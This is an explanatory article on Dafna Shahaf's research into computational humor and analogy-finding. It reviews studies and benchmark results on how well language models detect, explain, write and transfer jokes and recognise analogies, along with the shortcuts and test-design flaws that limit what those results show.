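# Dafna Shahaf on humor, analogy and whether language models understand

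## Who Dafna Shahaf is and why she studies humor and analogy

Dafna Shahaf is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Her group builds programs that handle jokes, analogies and other things people do by intuition, and tests how well existing AI systems handle them. According to the university's profile *Dafna Shahaf* (2021), she wants to help people make sense of large amounts of information and explores the boundary between what computers can and cannot yet do. Before joining the university, she earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, held a fellowship at Stanford and worked briefly at Microsoft. Many of her recent papers concern large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and its developers usually train it further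 to follow instructions. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs understand anything, and jokes and analogies are among the things they use to investigate the question.

Most of the evidence for Shahaf's views is in papers she wrote with other people. The papers listed on *Dafna Shahaf*, her author page in the ACL Anthology (an archive of research on language processing), often have a student or former student as first author, so a broad claim in an introduction may be a co-author's as much as hers. She wrote one short paper alone, in 2016. The few recordings of her speaking include a 2018 talk at an industry conference; a half-hour podcast interview, Lorica's *Computational humanness, analogy and innovation, and soft concepts* (2020); and an undated Hebrew lecture on cartoons, the Jerusalem Cinematheque's *What Makes the Computer Laugh?* A handful of general web searches in English and Hebrew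 found no talk or interview from 2023 or later, and no statement by her on catastrophic AI risk or regulation, though they may have missed some.

### Soft concepts

Shahaf's solo paper, *A Hard Look at Soft Concepts* (2016), opens with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's remark that every psychologist must at some point publish the sentence "The human being is the only animal that..." Studies of animals had refuted many endings to that sentence, and by 2016 computers were refuting others by winning at Go and the quiz show Jeopardy. Shahaf proposed treating the remaining endings, including humor and creativity, as a list of problems for computer science. She expected progress on them to make computers easier to work with and, more importantly in her view, to teach people something about human thought.

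Shahaf calls a concept soft if people recognize it when they see it but struggle to define it. She described two ways of making such a concept precise enough for a program. In the axiomatic approach, the researcher writes down what a good result must satisfy. Her example was the "metro map", which lays out a complicated news story as several lines, each a sequence of articles following one thread. A good line must be coherent throughout, which similarity between neighboring articles doesn't guarantee. The first and second articles may share half their words, and so may the second and third, while the first and third have nothing in common. Her method therefore looks for a small set of words that stay important along the whole line, and it scores the line by its weakest link. The map must also show how the threads connect and cover varied topics, so a second article on the same topic counts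 for less than the first. Students who used such maps to survey an unfamiliar research field found 73.1% of the relevant subtopics, compared with 46.4% for students who used Google Scholar.

Nobody could write down axioms for a funny caption in the same way, so she took a data-driven approach to humor. For *Inside Jokes* (2015), Shahaf, Horvitz and Mankoff collected people's rankings of captions submitted to The New Yorker's cartoon contest, then checked which proposals from the literature on humor matched the rankings. Funnier captions, for example, contained fewer proper nouns. A program using features like this picked the funnier of two captions 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful to an editor with thousands of entries to read, but a program can count proper nouns without any grasp of the cartoon. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it lets a system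 score well without the ability the test should measure.

Her group then moved on to scientific humor. In *How Did This Get Funded?!*, Shani, Borenstein and Shahaf (2021) trained programs to spot papers that might deserve an Ig Nobel prize, a satirical award for research that makes people laugh and then think. They noted that researchers often consider humor "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would require the full range of human intelligence, and chose a narrower task that would not. In *Computers have been able to detect scientific humor*, on the Israeli science site Hayadan, Shahaf and Chen Shani, then her doctoral student, explained that Ig Nobel humor is sophisticated and depends on knowing scientific culture, but that it is often recognizable from the title alone, which is short and has no plot. They said that computers able to deal with humor in all its shades still belonged to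 science fiction, but that computers able to deal with a specific task like theirs already existed.

Shani also said that odd research is worth caring about because it is close to innovation. Andre Geim won an Ig Nobel for levitating frogs with magnets and, a decade later, a Nobel Prize in physics.

### What a joke requires

*Can Computers Understand Humor?* (2022), by Shahaf and Shani, explains to children why humor is difficult for computers. In its example, Danny tells his mother that he does not want to go to school because the kids bother him and the teachers hate him. She answers that he must go, since he is the principal. Shahaf and Shani write that the joke is funny because the listener expected Danny to be a student. A computer would need expectations to notice the surprise, and in their account it has none, because computers do not experience the world and so do not know what usually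 happens.

This part of the argument was weak even in 2022. A language model's basic training teaches it what usually comes next, and it can compute how probable each token in a text was. An improbable continuation is a surprise, at least in a narrow statistical sense. Shahaf's group had already used this in the Ig Nobel project, where, according to Hayadan, they trained language models to supply expectations about what scientists normally study.

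But surprise alone does not make a joke, since a random word at the end of a sentence is surprising too. In *One Joke to Rule them All?*, Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025) suggest that many kinds of joke may share a mechanism called incongruity resolution. The listener hears something that clashes with what came before, then finds another reading that makes it fit. Danny's complaints first sound like a pupil's, but the last line shows that they suit an unpopular principal just as well.

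An example from the same paper shows how little of this depends on fluent writing. The researchers needed unfunny texts that closely resembled jokes, so they had the model GPT-4 Turbo rewrite jokes to remove the humor. One original was "Why can't milk cartons walk? Because they lactose". In the rewritten version, milk containers cannot move because they "lack appendages". Both answers are grammatical, and they mean nearly the same thing because "lactose" sounds like "lack toes", but only the original has two readings for the listener to find.

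The second reading often also depends on something outside the text. A listener who has never heard the phrase "orange is the new black" will miss the reference in "40 is the new 30". In *Catchphrase*, Sweed and Shahaf (2021) trained models to detect this type of reference. The University of Bern's *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?* adds the unspoken norms of a subculture, along with timing and tone of voice, which written training data may not record. People also disagree about what is funny, as Shahaf and Shani point out with the old joke about 6 being afraid of 7, so it is hard to find correct answers to test against. In the cartoon study, Shahaf and her co-authors kept only pairs of captions on which at least 80% of the judges agreed, which makes the scores less noisy but leaves out the humor that people disagree about.

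### What an analogy requires

Tong, a researcher interviewed in the University of Amsterdam's *AI still struggles to get the joke* (2026), says that metaphors and jokes both require people to connect ideas that do not obviously belong together. Analogies do too, but the connection in an analogy can be described much more exactly.

Shahaf's group relies on structure mapping, a theory that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. In this theory, an analogy maps the things in one domain (the base) to the things in another (the target) so that their relations match, whether or not the things themselves look alike. *ParallelPARC* (Sultan, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an electrical circuit and a water pump. Electrons correspond to water and the wire to the pipe. Although electrons are not a liquid, the analogy works because they move through a wire as water flows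 in a pipe.

Sultan and Shahaf (2022), in *Life is a Circus and We are the Clowns*, turned the theory into a quantity that a program can try to maximize. Write R(a, b) for the set of relations that a bears to b, and M(a) for the thing in the target that a mapping M assigns to a. The score of the mapping is then

score(M) = sum, over all ordered pairs (a, b) in the base, of sim( R(a, b), R(M(a), M(b)) )

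where sim measures how similar two sets of relations are and grows when they share many distinct ones. Order counts. Electrons move through the wire, but the wire does not move through the electrons, so a mapping that sends electrons to the pipe and the wire to the water scores badly. Two things in the base may not share a counterpart. A thing may also stay unmapped, in which case its pairs add nothing to the score.

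Relations can also be related to each other. In a pump, pulling the piston raises the water's pressure above the pressure in the pipe, and this difference causes the water to flow. "Causes" links one event to another, and Gentner's theory treats it as a higher-order relation. A good analogy preserves these links too. Two texts can mention all the same actions but not be analogous, because the actions happen in a different order or for different reasons. A reader or model that checks only whether the verbs match will miss this.

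Early programs for finding analogies took hand-written logical statements as input. In 1992 David Chalmers and colleagues argued that the person who wrote those statements had already done the creative part, because finding the match is easy once someone has described the solar system and the atom in matching formulas. Shahaf's group responded to this objection by changing the input. Sultan and Shahaf start from ordinary paragraphs, while *FAME* (Jacob, Shani and Shahaf, 2023) starts from lists of names such as "sun" and "Earth" and has to find the relations between them itself.

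Sultan and Shahaf also wrote in 2022 that analogy-making gives rise to reasoning, abstraction and counterfactual inference, and that even the best AI systems of the time lacked these abilities. They cited other researchers' view that a system needs analogy to avoid breaking down in unfamiliar domains. Two years later Sultan, Bitton and colleagues wrote that current systems still could not adapt to new situations through analogy. Both papers make these claims in their opening lines, but their experiments support something weaker. In the 2024 paper, people beat the best models at recognizing analogies by about 13 percentage points, a real gap but too small to show that the models simply lack the ability. Keith Holyoak, a psychologist who has spent his career on analogy, writes in The Psychologist that there is now a serious question whether AI has equaled or even exceeded people at it.

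### Analogies for inventors

Shahaf also has a practical reason for working on analogy, whatever the answer to that question. The European Research Council funds her project on mining analogies from patents and scientific papers. The project's summary on CORDIS, *Boosting discoveries through automation of analogy-finding*, gives two historical examples. The Greek philosopher Chrysippus watched water and guessed that sound was a wave, and the Wright brothers worked out how to steer an aircraft by analogy with twisting a cardboard box. Inventors today can draw on millions of documents, but they search them mostly by keyword, which would not connect aircraft steering to a cardboard box. Shahaf made a similar case to an industry audience in 2018. According to the abstract of her talk, published by the organizer, O'Reilly, structural similarity is central to analogy, but standard machine-learning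 measures struggled to capture it.

The project has three parts: representing ideas so that a program can compare them, giving the program common sense and the ability to abstract, and helping people adapt what it finds to their own problem. CORDIS's *Scaling Up Innovation through Analogy Mining*, a progress report running to June 2024, describes a working search engine that led PhD-level researchers to more creative ideas than the alternatives the team compared it with. *Finding your MUSE* (Sweed, Hakim and colleagues, 2025) presents a later system that draws suggestions from 500,000 patents. In the user study, 75% of the ideas from people who saw the suggestions counted as creative, compared with 49% from people who saw none.

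These studies measure what people do with the output. A search engine that finds the cardboard box can help an inventor even if it doesn't understand why the box is relevant, because the inventor can work that out. Good results are therefore evidence that the tools are useful, but only weak evidence that the programs understand analogies.

### Detecting, explaining, producing, transferring

Saying that a model "gets" jokes could mean several things. The model might label the line about milk cartons as a joke, which is humor detection. It might explain the joke by pointing out that "lactose" sounds like "lack toes". It might produce a new joke of the same type. Or it might transfer, which means succeeding on a kind of joke that wasn't in its training examples.

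None of these guarantees the others. A detector can rely on a shortcut such as sentence length. A model asked to explain a joke doesn't have to work out whether there is one, and if the joke is well known, the explanation may have been in its training data. A model that produces a good joke may be repeating one. Shortcuts are less likely to transfer, because a cue that gives away one type of joke may be useless for the next. Turgeman and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to tell satirical headlines from real ones, and it reached 97% accuracy. Without further training, it scored 56% on dad jokes, where guessing would give 50%.

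Language models also seem better at recognizing analogies than at writing them. For *ParallelPARC*, Sultan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write pairs of paragraphs meant to be analogous. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that fewer than 30% of the pairs were. GPT-4, shown 30 labeled examples, then agreed with the majority of human judges 85% of the time about which pairs were good. This comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-4 was also the stronger model and the paper does not show how many analogies written by GPT-4 would have passed.

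## What language models get right and wrong about humor

Shahaf's first humor programs, which were not LLMs, mostly measured how a text was phrased. In the New Yorker caption study, the program had no access to the cartoon images. People gave it two lists of words for each cartoon, one for the setting and one for whatever was odd about it. For one cartoon the lists were "office, workplace, secretary, phone" and "stairway, sky, heaven". The program compared these words with the caption and measured how unusual and readable the caption was.

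Thousands of people had captioned each cartoon, so Shahaf and colleagues could compare different wordings of the same joke. For a picture of a car with animal legs, 1,096 people joked that it was a "hybrid". When two captions made the same joke, the program picked the funnier one 69% of the time, compared with 64% for any two captions. The funnier versions used simpler language and tended to leave the joke until the end. The program failed when the humor depended on more than phrasing. The magazine's editor had shortlisted "Looks like you just missed Him" for the office cartoon, but parts of the program ignored capital letters and so could not detect the reference to God.

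The Ig Nobel project of 2021 had more data. Shani and colleagues collected the titles of 1,707 funny papers, 211 of them Ig Nobel winners and 1,496 from forums and blogs. They added 1,707 ordinary titles, chosen at random from an academic search engine. They took 127 features from the literature on humor to measure whether a title was surprising, simple or crude, or contained words that people find funny in themselves, such as "nincompoop". Combinations of features, such as simplicity and surprise, worked especially well. For example, children learn the word "cats" early, but few people expect it in a title that begins "On the rheology of".

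A small neural network that used only these features classified 89.7% of titles correctly. Adding them to SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, raised its score from 91.0% to 92.2%. But two simple programs that used only which words a title contained reached 76% and 78%, so vocabulary alone was enough to classify many of the titles. A detector trained on sarcasm scored 48%, no better than guessing, which was an early sign that skill at one kind of humor might not carry over to another.

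### Picking the winning card

In the Ig Nobel data and many other humor datasets, the jokes and non-jokes come from different sources, so a model can learn to recognize the source rather than the humor. Ofer and Shahaf avoided this problem in *Cards Against AI* (2022) by using data from the party game Cards Against Humanity. Players fill in the blank on a prompt card, such as "TSA guidelines now prohibit ___ on airplanes", with a punchline card, which is often offensive. In the online version, one player sees a prompt and ten punchlines and picks the funniest. Ofer and Shahaf obtained records of about 300,000 rounds and trained models to predict the player's choice.

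Their main model was right 20.4% of the time, about twice the 10% expected from guessing. It still scored 20.4% when they hid the prompt. Choosing the card with the best past record did slightly better, at 20.7%. Short, crude cards won often, while "The significance of eyes in King Lear" almost never won.

This is a shortcut because the game is about how a card fits the prompt. "Dying" is not much of a joke alone, but as an answer to "What makes life worth living?" it won more often than the card's usual record would predict. So players respond to the combination at least sometimes, while the models mostly did not. The models had little chance to learn to, since 77% of the winning combinations had won only once. On cards absent from the training data, accuracy fell to 14.6%. A model that saw only the prompt scored 9.9%, which was inevitable because all ten cards in a round share the same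 prompt, so it had no basis for choosing among them.

These were small models that trained in minutes on a PC. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of task to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 between January and March 2026. Each model played 4,947 rounds twice, with the cards in a different order the second time. The models matched the human choice in only 13% to 18% of rounds. Picking the most popular card would have matched the human choice in 19%.

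That comparison shows less than it may seem to. The popularity method had learned players' preferences from 84,110 rounds of the game, whereas the LLMs had no examples and had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Each round also records only one player's choice. Nobody knows how often a second player would have picked the same card, so 18% could be far below what people achieve or close to it.

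DeepSeek's model favored the third card in the list and Grok favored the last one, though a card's position has nothing to do with humor. Fettach and colleagues then built a simple formula that used only the topic and position of each card, not the prompt. It predicted Grok's choice in 36% of rounds, but GPT-5.2's in only 17%. Pairs of models agreed with each other in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with people. All five models chose jokes about the body more often than people did, and jokes about politics or identity less often. The researchers suspect that safety training steers models away from the game's more transgressive jokes. That might explain why the models chose fewer political jokes, but it fits poorly with four of them choosing more sexual jokes than the human players did.

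### From one kind of joke to another

*One Joke to Rule them All?* is the group's most direct test of transfer. Turgeman and colleagues used four collections of short English texts:

- **Amazon questions.** Customers' questions about products, which people had labeled as funny or not. One customer asks whether a plastic banana case will protect bananas from wolves.
- **One-liners.** Single-sentence jokes, mixed with news headlines, proverbs and ordinary sentences.
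- **Headlines.** Satirical headlines from The Onion, mixed with real ones.
- **Dad jokes.** Popular jokes from a Reddit forum, mixed with the unfunny rewrites that GPT-4 Turbo produced.

They cut each collection to 6,250 texts, half of them funny, and fine-tuned (further trained) two models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They chose these models partly because both began near chance, with scores of 40% to 56%, which left room to improve. They trained each model on one, two or three of the collections and tested it on all four. The table gives Mistral's accuracy after training on a single collection.

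| Trained on | Amazon | Dad jokes | Headlines | One-liners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91% | 62% | 75% | 72% |
| Dad jokes | 69% | 94% | 68% | 71% |
| Headlines | 65% | 56% | 97% | 62% |
| One-liners | 64% | 51% | 67% | 95% |

Mistral and LLaMA-2 scored between 87% and 97% on the kind of humor they had trained on. They did much worse on other kinds, though usually better than chance. Mistral's best score on a different kind was 75%, when it was trained on Amazon questions and tested on headlines. LLaMA-2's was 70%, when it was trained on dad jokes and tested on one-liners.

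Training on more varied humor helped somewhat. The training set always had 5,000 texts, so training on three collections meant using only a third as many texts from each. Even so, using three collections instead of one raised average accuracy on unfamiliar humor by 4.05 percentage points for LLaMA-2 and 1.88 for Mistral. Accuracy on familiar humor fell by less than two points. Mistral's whole gain came from adding a second collection, and adding a third did not raise its average accuracy further.

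Dad jokes were the exception. After training on the other three collections, Mistral scored 55% on them and LLaMA-2 scored 57%, slightly less than each had averaged after training on just one. Yet for every other collection, the best pair to train on included dad jokes.

Turgeman and colleagues attribute this to the jokes. Dad jokes often tell a story and draw on puns, irony and cultural references, so in their view a model learns a lot from them but can't easily learn to handle them from simpler humor. The way the researchers built the collections suggests another explanation, which the paper does not discuss.

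In the headline and one-liner collections, the jokes and non-jokes come from different sources, so a model can score well by learning the style of The Onion or of proverbs. That won't work on the dad jokes, because the non-jokes are rewritten jokes from the same forum. In one example the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo to imitate, the joke calls a talkative grizzly "unbearable", and the rewrite changes only that word, to "intolerable". A model that has learned only what jokes sound like will label both versions funny and be right half the time. Mistral scored close to that, 51%, on dad jokes after training on one-liners. Amazon's funny and serious questions also come from a single site, and models trained on them transferred to dad jokes better than models trained on headlines or one-liners.

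The rewrites also leave room for shortcuts. To recognize the milk-carton joke for the right reason, a model has to connect "lactose" with "lack toes", although its input is spelling, not sound. Thaniserikaran and Harikrishnan, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*, found that giving an LLM-based system pronunciation information made it better at detecting puns like this. But a model could also recognize the joke merely because "lactose" is a strange word to find after "they", while "lack appendages" is ordinary English. Or it could learn to recognize GPT-4 Turbo's writing style. Style can't fully explain the results, since models trained on dad jokes also did better than chance on headlines and Amazon questions, none of which GPT-4 Turbo had written.

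An older study partly supports the idea that jokes are harder to detect when the non-jokes closely match them. *You Told Me That Joke Twice* (Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski, 2023) compared humor detectors across nine datasets. Two consist of edited headlines, one made by turning Onion headlines serious with as few changes as possible and the other by making real headlines funny in the same way. The researchers also tested the ChatGPT of early 2023 on all nine datasets, without giving it any training examples. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses jokes or flags serious texts. ChatGPT scored 0.42 and 0.56 on the edited headlines but at least 0.67 on each of the other datasets. However, some of the edited headlines may not have been very funny, which could also have lowered the scores.

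The evidence that close matches also make better training material is much weaker. A detector trained on real headlines that people had made funny had an average F1 of only 0.35 across the datasets. One trained on the Onion pairs averaged 0.73, but it also labeled as funny 93% of the exchanges from Dickens's *The Old Curiosity Shop* and 97% of those from *The Walking Dead*, a horror series. Labeling every text as funny gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts in a test are jokes.

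The close rewrites probably explain part of why models trained on the other collections did poorly on dad jokes, but not why dad jokes were good training data. A direct test would mix the same dad jokes with ordinary Reddit posts and see whether those models did better.

The choice of models also limits what anyone can conclude about LLMs in general. Turgeman and colleagues used base versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, which weren't trained to follow instructions, so their poor starting scores may partly reflect trouble with the task format. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT scored an F1 of 0.77 on a version of the same one-liner collection without being given any examples. It doesn't seem to have relied simply on memorized text. When Baranov and colleagues gave it the openings of 12,000 jokes, it completed only 54 word for word, though a model might recognize a joke it can't reproduce.

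A workshop published a version of Turgeman and colleagues' paper in July 2026, with the same main results. The subtitle changed from "Generalizing Humor" to "Generalizing Humor Detection", which describes the experiments better.

### Explaining jokes and ranking them

In 2023 Jack Hessel and colleagues returned to the New Yorker contest with more demanding tasks. One was to pick which of five captions belonged to a given cartoon. The best model that worked from the image got 62% right, and people got 94%. The task depends little on taste, because a reader can see that a caption belongs to a cartoon without finding it funny.

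Another of their tasks was choosing the funnier of two captions for a cartoon, much as Shahaf had asked in 2015. The best models managed about 67%. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised this to 82.4% in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, with Robert Mankoff, who had worked with Shahaf on the original caption study, as a co-author. In the 2025 study, each pair contained one caption that voters had ranked in the top ten and one ranked around 1,000th. The team improved the system in stages, which shows where the gain came from.

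They began with GPT-4o, which worked from written descriptions of the cartoons and scored 70%. Nearly a quarter of those descriptions contained mistakes. One described a turtle facing a snake when the cartoon showed two snakes, one of them swallowing an animal. Correcting the descriptions raised the score to 73%. Adding explanations of the captions by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, raised it to 76%, while explanations by GPT-4o lowered it to 71%. Telling the model to judge like a particular type of reader made little difference. Most of the remaining gain came from fine-tuning GPT-4o on the votes of the contest's audience.

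A humor expert on the project judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured what was funny about the cartoon. If that is right, the system already understood most of the jokes when it scored 76%, but it lacked knowledge of what New Yorker voters like. The 82.4% score is therefore better evidence that a model can learn an audience's taste than that it learned to understand more jokes. The abstract describes this score as matching world-renowned human experts, but a later passage puts expert performance at 90%. The experts also had the actual cartoons, while the model had corrected descriptions.

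Models that explain cartoons well may not explain other kinds of humor well. In 2025, Tyler Loakman, William Thorne and Chenghua Lin tested LLMs on jokes ranging from traditional puns to topical ones. According to Turgeman and colleagues' summary, none of the models could consistently explain every type. Topical jokes require knowledge of events as well as language. Shahaf's program had the same difficulty in 2015 with the caption "I liked the old NSA better", which it marked down for containing a proper noun.

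Language models also have trouble with humor that depends on culture. A pilot study in the 2026 workshop proceedings tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Arabic humor, some of which depends on switching between formal Arabic and a local dialect. The models repeatedly had difficulty with sarcasm, dialect words and cultural references. The study illustrates its categories with only thirteen examples, so it can show kinds of failure but not how common they are.

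### Writing jokes

Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting reported in 2023 that ChatGPT told the same few jokes over and over, and they identified the 25 it told most often. More recent results are better, at least for some styles of humor. In *The Roast of GPT4o* (2026), Lemmens, Genette and colleagues asked people to rate insults from televised celebrity roasts and insults written by GPT-4o, without telling them which were which. The ratings did not differ significantly. People were also poor at guessing who had written each insult, even though GPT-4o kept imitating comedians with the same phrases.

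It is less clear that larger models are funnier. For *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?* (2026), Agrawal and Mamidi had five versions of Qwen3, with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, write jokes on 50 themes. An automated judge ranked the models in exact order of size. Human judges found no significant difference overall, though they preferred the largest model on the themes where they agreed with each other. A joke's length and its position in the comparison also swayed the automated judge much more than they swayed people, similar to the models that played Cards Against Humanity. Developers who use an LLM to grade jokes may therefore see progress that an audience would not notice.

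A joke that people like may still be an old one. In *Navigating the Joke Space*, Amir, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure originality by comparing new jokes with a million from Reddit. They tested the method on 400 jokes by GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 and 80 from a specialized joke-writing system, all of which three professional comedians also rated. The best combination of measures had a correlation of 0.40 with the comedians' ratings of originality. That is enough to help sort thousands of jokes, but not to decide whether a particular one is new.

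## What language models get right and wrong about analogy

Before testing LLMs on analogies, Shahaf's group built two programs that find analogies by an explicit procedure. Both look for the mapping that best preserves relations, as structure mapping requires, and show the user which relations each match is based on.

### Finding a mapping step by step

Sultan and Shahaf illustrate their 2022 program with two texts, one about an animal cell and the other about a factory. In the cell, mitochondria provide energy and the plasma membrane controls what goes in and out. In the factory, electrical generators provide energy and security guards control who goes in and out.

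The program begins by replacing pronouns with the nouns they stand for. A language model then turns each sentence into short questions and answers. For example, the answer to "What provides something?" is "the mitochondria" in one text and "the electrical generators" in the other. Next, the program groups different names for the same thing, such as "the cell" and "the animal cell". To match things across the two texts, it compares only the questions. Two things that answer similar questions probably play similar roles, and the match is stronger if they share several different questions. Finally, it builds a full mapping by adding one match at a time, keeping only the most promising partial mappings at each step. For the cell and the factory, all its matches were correct, but it missed two, including the one between ribosomes and machines.

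Volunteers then made their own mappings for 14 pairs of texts about scientific processes and 14 pairs of stories from psychology experiments. The program's matches agreed with theirs 87% of the time on the processes and 94% on the stories. Those figures use the program's three highest-scoring mappings. For its top mapping alone, they were 82% and 88%, and that mapping included only about two thirds of the volunteers' matches. The program had picked out the process pairs as analogous in an earlier experiment, which may have made them easier to map.

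FAME, the 2023 program by Jacob and colleagues, finds relations between the names it is given by searching databases of everyday facts, querying GPT-3, and collecting Google's suggested endings for queries such as "How does Earth ... Sun". Some of what it finds is nonsense, such as the claim that a footballer can iron, but it solved 81.2% of 80 problems with two things on each side. On 36 larger problems, it got the whole mapping right 77.8% of the time, compared with 13.1% for guessing. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than FAME on the small problems, though the researchers found some of the answers online. On the larger problems, which were new, GPT-3.5 scored 44% or 58%, depending on the prompt format.

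FAME also did better than people in one experiment, solving nine of ten problems while 304 volunteers averaged 70.2%. In the problem that people found hardest, water corresponds to heat and pressure to temperature, but 15% of the volunteers swapped heat and temperature. Jacob and colleagues suggest that people associate water with temperature. FAME compares only relations, so that association could not affect its answers.

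FAME's result suggests that finding the right mapping takes little understanding once the relations are available, which is close to what Chalmers and colleagues argued in 1992. It doesn't show that FAME understands heat better than the volunteers did. FAME gets its relations from text written by people and from GPT-3. Without GPT-3, its score on the small problems fell from 85% to 57.5% when the two sides of the analogy came from similar domains, and from 77.5% to 50% when they came from distant ones.

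A correct mapping is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the test also includes cases where matching the relations gives the wrong answer. Sultan and Shahaf had noticed one such case in their own program, which ignores the order of events and so would treat a process and its reverse as analogous.

### The submarine that hears the echo first

*ParallelPARC* turned this weakness into a test for LLMs. Psychologists had written analogies between full paragraphs by hand, but the largest existing set had 18, and Sultan and colleagues wanted far more. They took 390 titles of texts about scientific processes and had GPT-3.5 propose analogous processes in engineering, natural science, social science and biomedicine. When they asked for everything in one step, GPT-3.5 mostly copied the original text and changed the nouns. A paragraph about sediment became one about the economy, in which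 "money is deposited again in a new place". They got better results by first asking for a subject and a list of matching relations, then for a paragraph based on them.

This gave them 4,288 candidates, most of them bad. One common fault was that the relations didn't match, as with rain that falls and a rotor that rotates. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 sort the candidates, and people checked the ones it was most confident about, whether it had accepted or rejected them. A pair counted as an analogy only if all three people who checked it agreed that it was one. The researchers stopped when they had 310 analogies, after people had checked 828 pairs.

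GPT-4 then wrote a distractor for each analogy. It listed the events in the second paragraph, swapped two that had to happen in a set order, and rewrote the paragraph in the new order. In one example, the original paragraph explains that bats send out sound waves, receive the echoes and interpret them to find prey. In the analogous paragraph, a submarine sends out sound waves, which bounce off objects and return as an echo, and the submarine interprets the echo. In the distractor, the submarine interprets the echo and only then sends out the sound. The submarine still emits waves and interprets an echo, so the relations are the same, but the causal chain no longer makes sense.

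In the main test, people and models had to decide whether two paragraphs were analogous. Half the pairs were analogies, a quarter were distractors, and a quarter paired the original paragraph with a random one on another subject. The models judged 620 pairs. Crowd workers judged 100, with three people voting on each, then saw examples of their mistakes and judged 40 new pairs. The researchers also gave GPT-4 five of its own mistakes as examples. The table shows how often each group was right.

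| | Overall | Analogies | Random paragraphs | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before guidance | 79% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| People, after guidance | 92.5% | 95% | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4, five examples | 78% | 86.5% | 98.1% | 40.7% |

The overall scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a shortcut could achieve. A program that checked whether the relations matched but ignored their order would accept every analogy and every distractor. If it also rejected every random paragraph, it would score 75%, only 4.5 points less than GPT-4 scored without examples. FlanT5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, scored nearly as high after the researchers fine-tuned it on other analogies from the project, with 74.4% overall but only 27.1% on the distractors.

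### How large is the gap?

The paper reports that people outscored GPT-4 by 13 points, but this compares people after guidance (92.5%) with GPT-4 before it (79.5%). Without guidance, people and GPT-4 scored almost the same. When both had guidance, people were 14.5 points ahead, because they learned from their mistakes and GPT-4 did not.

The human score comes from a small sample. People got 37 of 40 pairs right after guidance, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 97%. Their 80% on distractors means they got eight out of ten right. Each human answer was also a majority vote of three people, which hides individual mistakes, while GPT-4 answered alone.

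The results from before guidance are better evidence of a real difference between people and GPT-4, even though their overall scores were the same. People accepted 58% of the analogies and none of the 25 distractors, while GPT-4 accepted 95% of the analogies but also 65% of the distractors. People were too strict, but they were much better at telling analogies from distractors.

GPT-4's part in building the test complicates this comparison. Most of the 310 analogies had probably passed GPT-4's own check, so its 95.2% on them is partly circular. Two members of the team also checked 100 of the distractors it wrote and found 15 faulty. Ten came from paragraphs in which no event depended on another, and in the other five GPT-4 had swapped the wrong events. Some of these faulty distractors may reasonably be called analogous to the original, but faults in about 15% of the distractors can't explain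 why GPT-4 accepted 65% of them.

GPT-4 usually swapped the right events, so it could work out which event had to come first when the task required it. It also did better when it could compare the two versions directly. In a multiple-choice test with four paragraphs, including the right answer and its distractor, it chose the best analogy 83.2% of the time and the distractor only about 15% of the time. People scored 96% on 50 such questions after receiving guidance.

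These results suggest that GPT-4 could often detect the wrong order but did not treat it as a reason to reject the analogy. That may be a defensible reading of the question, since the muddled paragraph is still about sonar, and sonar is analogous to echolocation. A model that relied more on what it had learned about submarines than on the paragraph would accept the pair. Three of the five examples were distractors, which should have made clear that order mattered, but GPT-4's score on distractors rose by only six points.

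Surface matches also caused errors with pictures. In *IRFL*, Yosef, Bitton and Shahaf (2023) asked image models to choose which of four pictures best showed the meaning of an idiom. The best model was right 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while people were right 97% of the time. In at least 92% of its mistakes, each model chose a picture of something the phrase mentions literally.

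### Newer models on similar tests

The idea for the *ParallelPARC* distractors came from stories that Gentner and colleagues published in 1993. In one, a principal raises his own salary but not the teachers', and a teacher takes revenge by setting fire to his office. In the analogous story, a captain goes on vacation but makes his crew stay on the ship, and a sailor takes revenge by blowing up the captain's cabin. The false analogy has nearly the same events but no revenge, because the impatient sailor attacks the cabin first, and the captain then announces his vacation and keeps the crew on board to repair the ship.

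Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, gave 18 of these problems to models from 2024. GPT-4o chose the right story 82% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model they tested 85%, the same as people. When the models wrote themselves hints before answering, the scores rose to 89% and 92%.

This is evidence of progress, but the task is easier than the yes-or-no version of *ParallelPARC* because the model sees the true and false analogies together. The stories are also old enough to have been in the training data. And BERT, a model from 2018, picked the right story in 78% of the problems when the researchers used it only to measure how similar the texts were. The problems that were difficult for the larger models were not the same ones that were difficult for people, which suggests that the models solved them differently.

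Inani and colleagues put the correct story first in half the trials because Lewis and Mitchell had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 89% on such problems when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second. The order of the answers made no difference to people.

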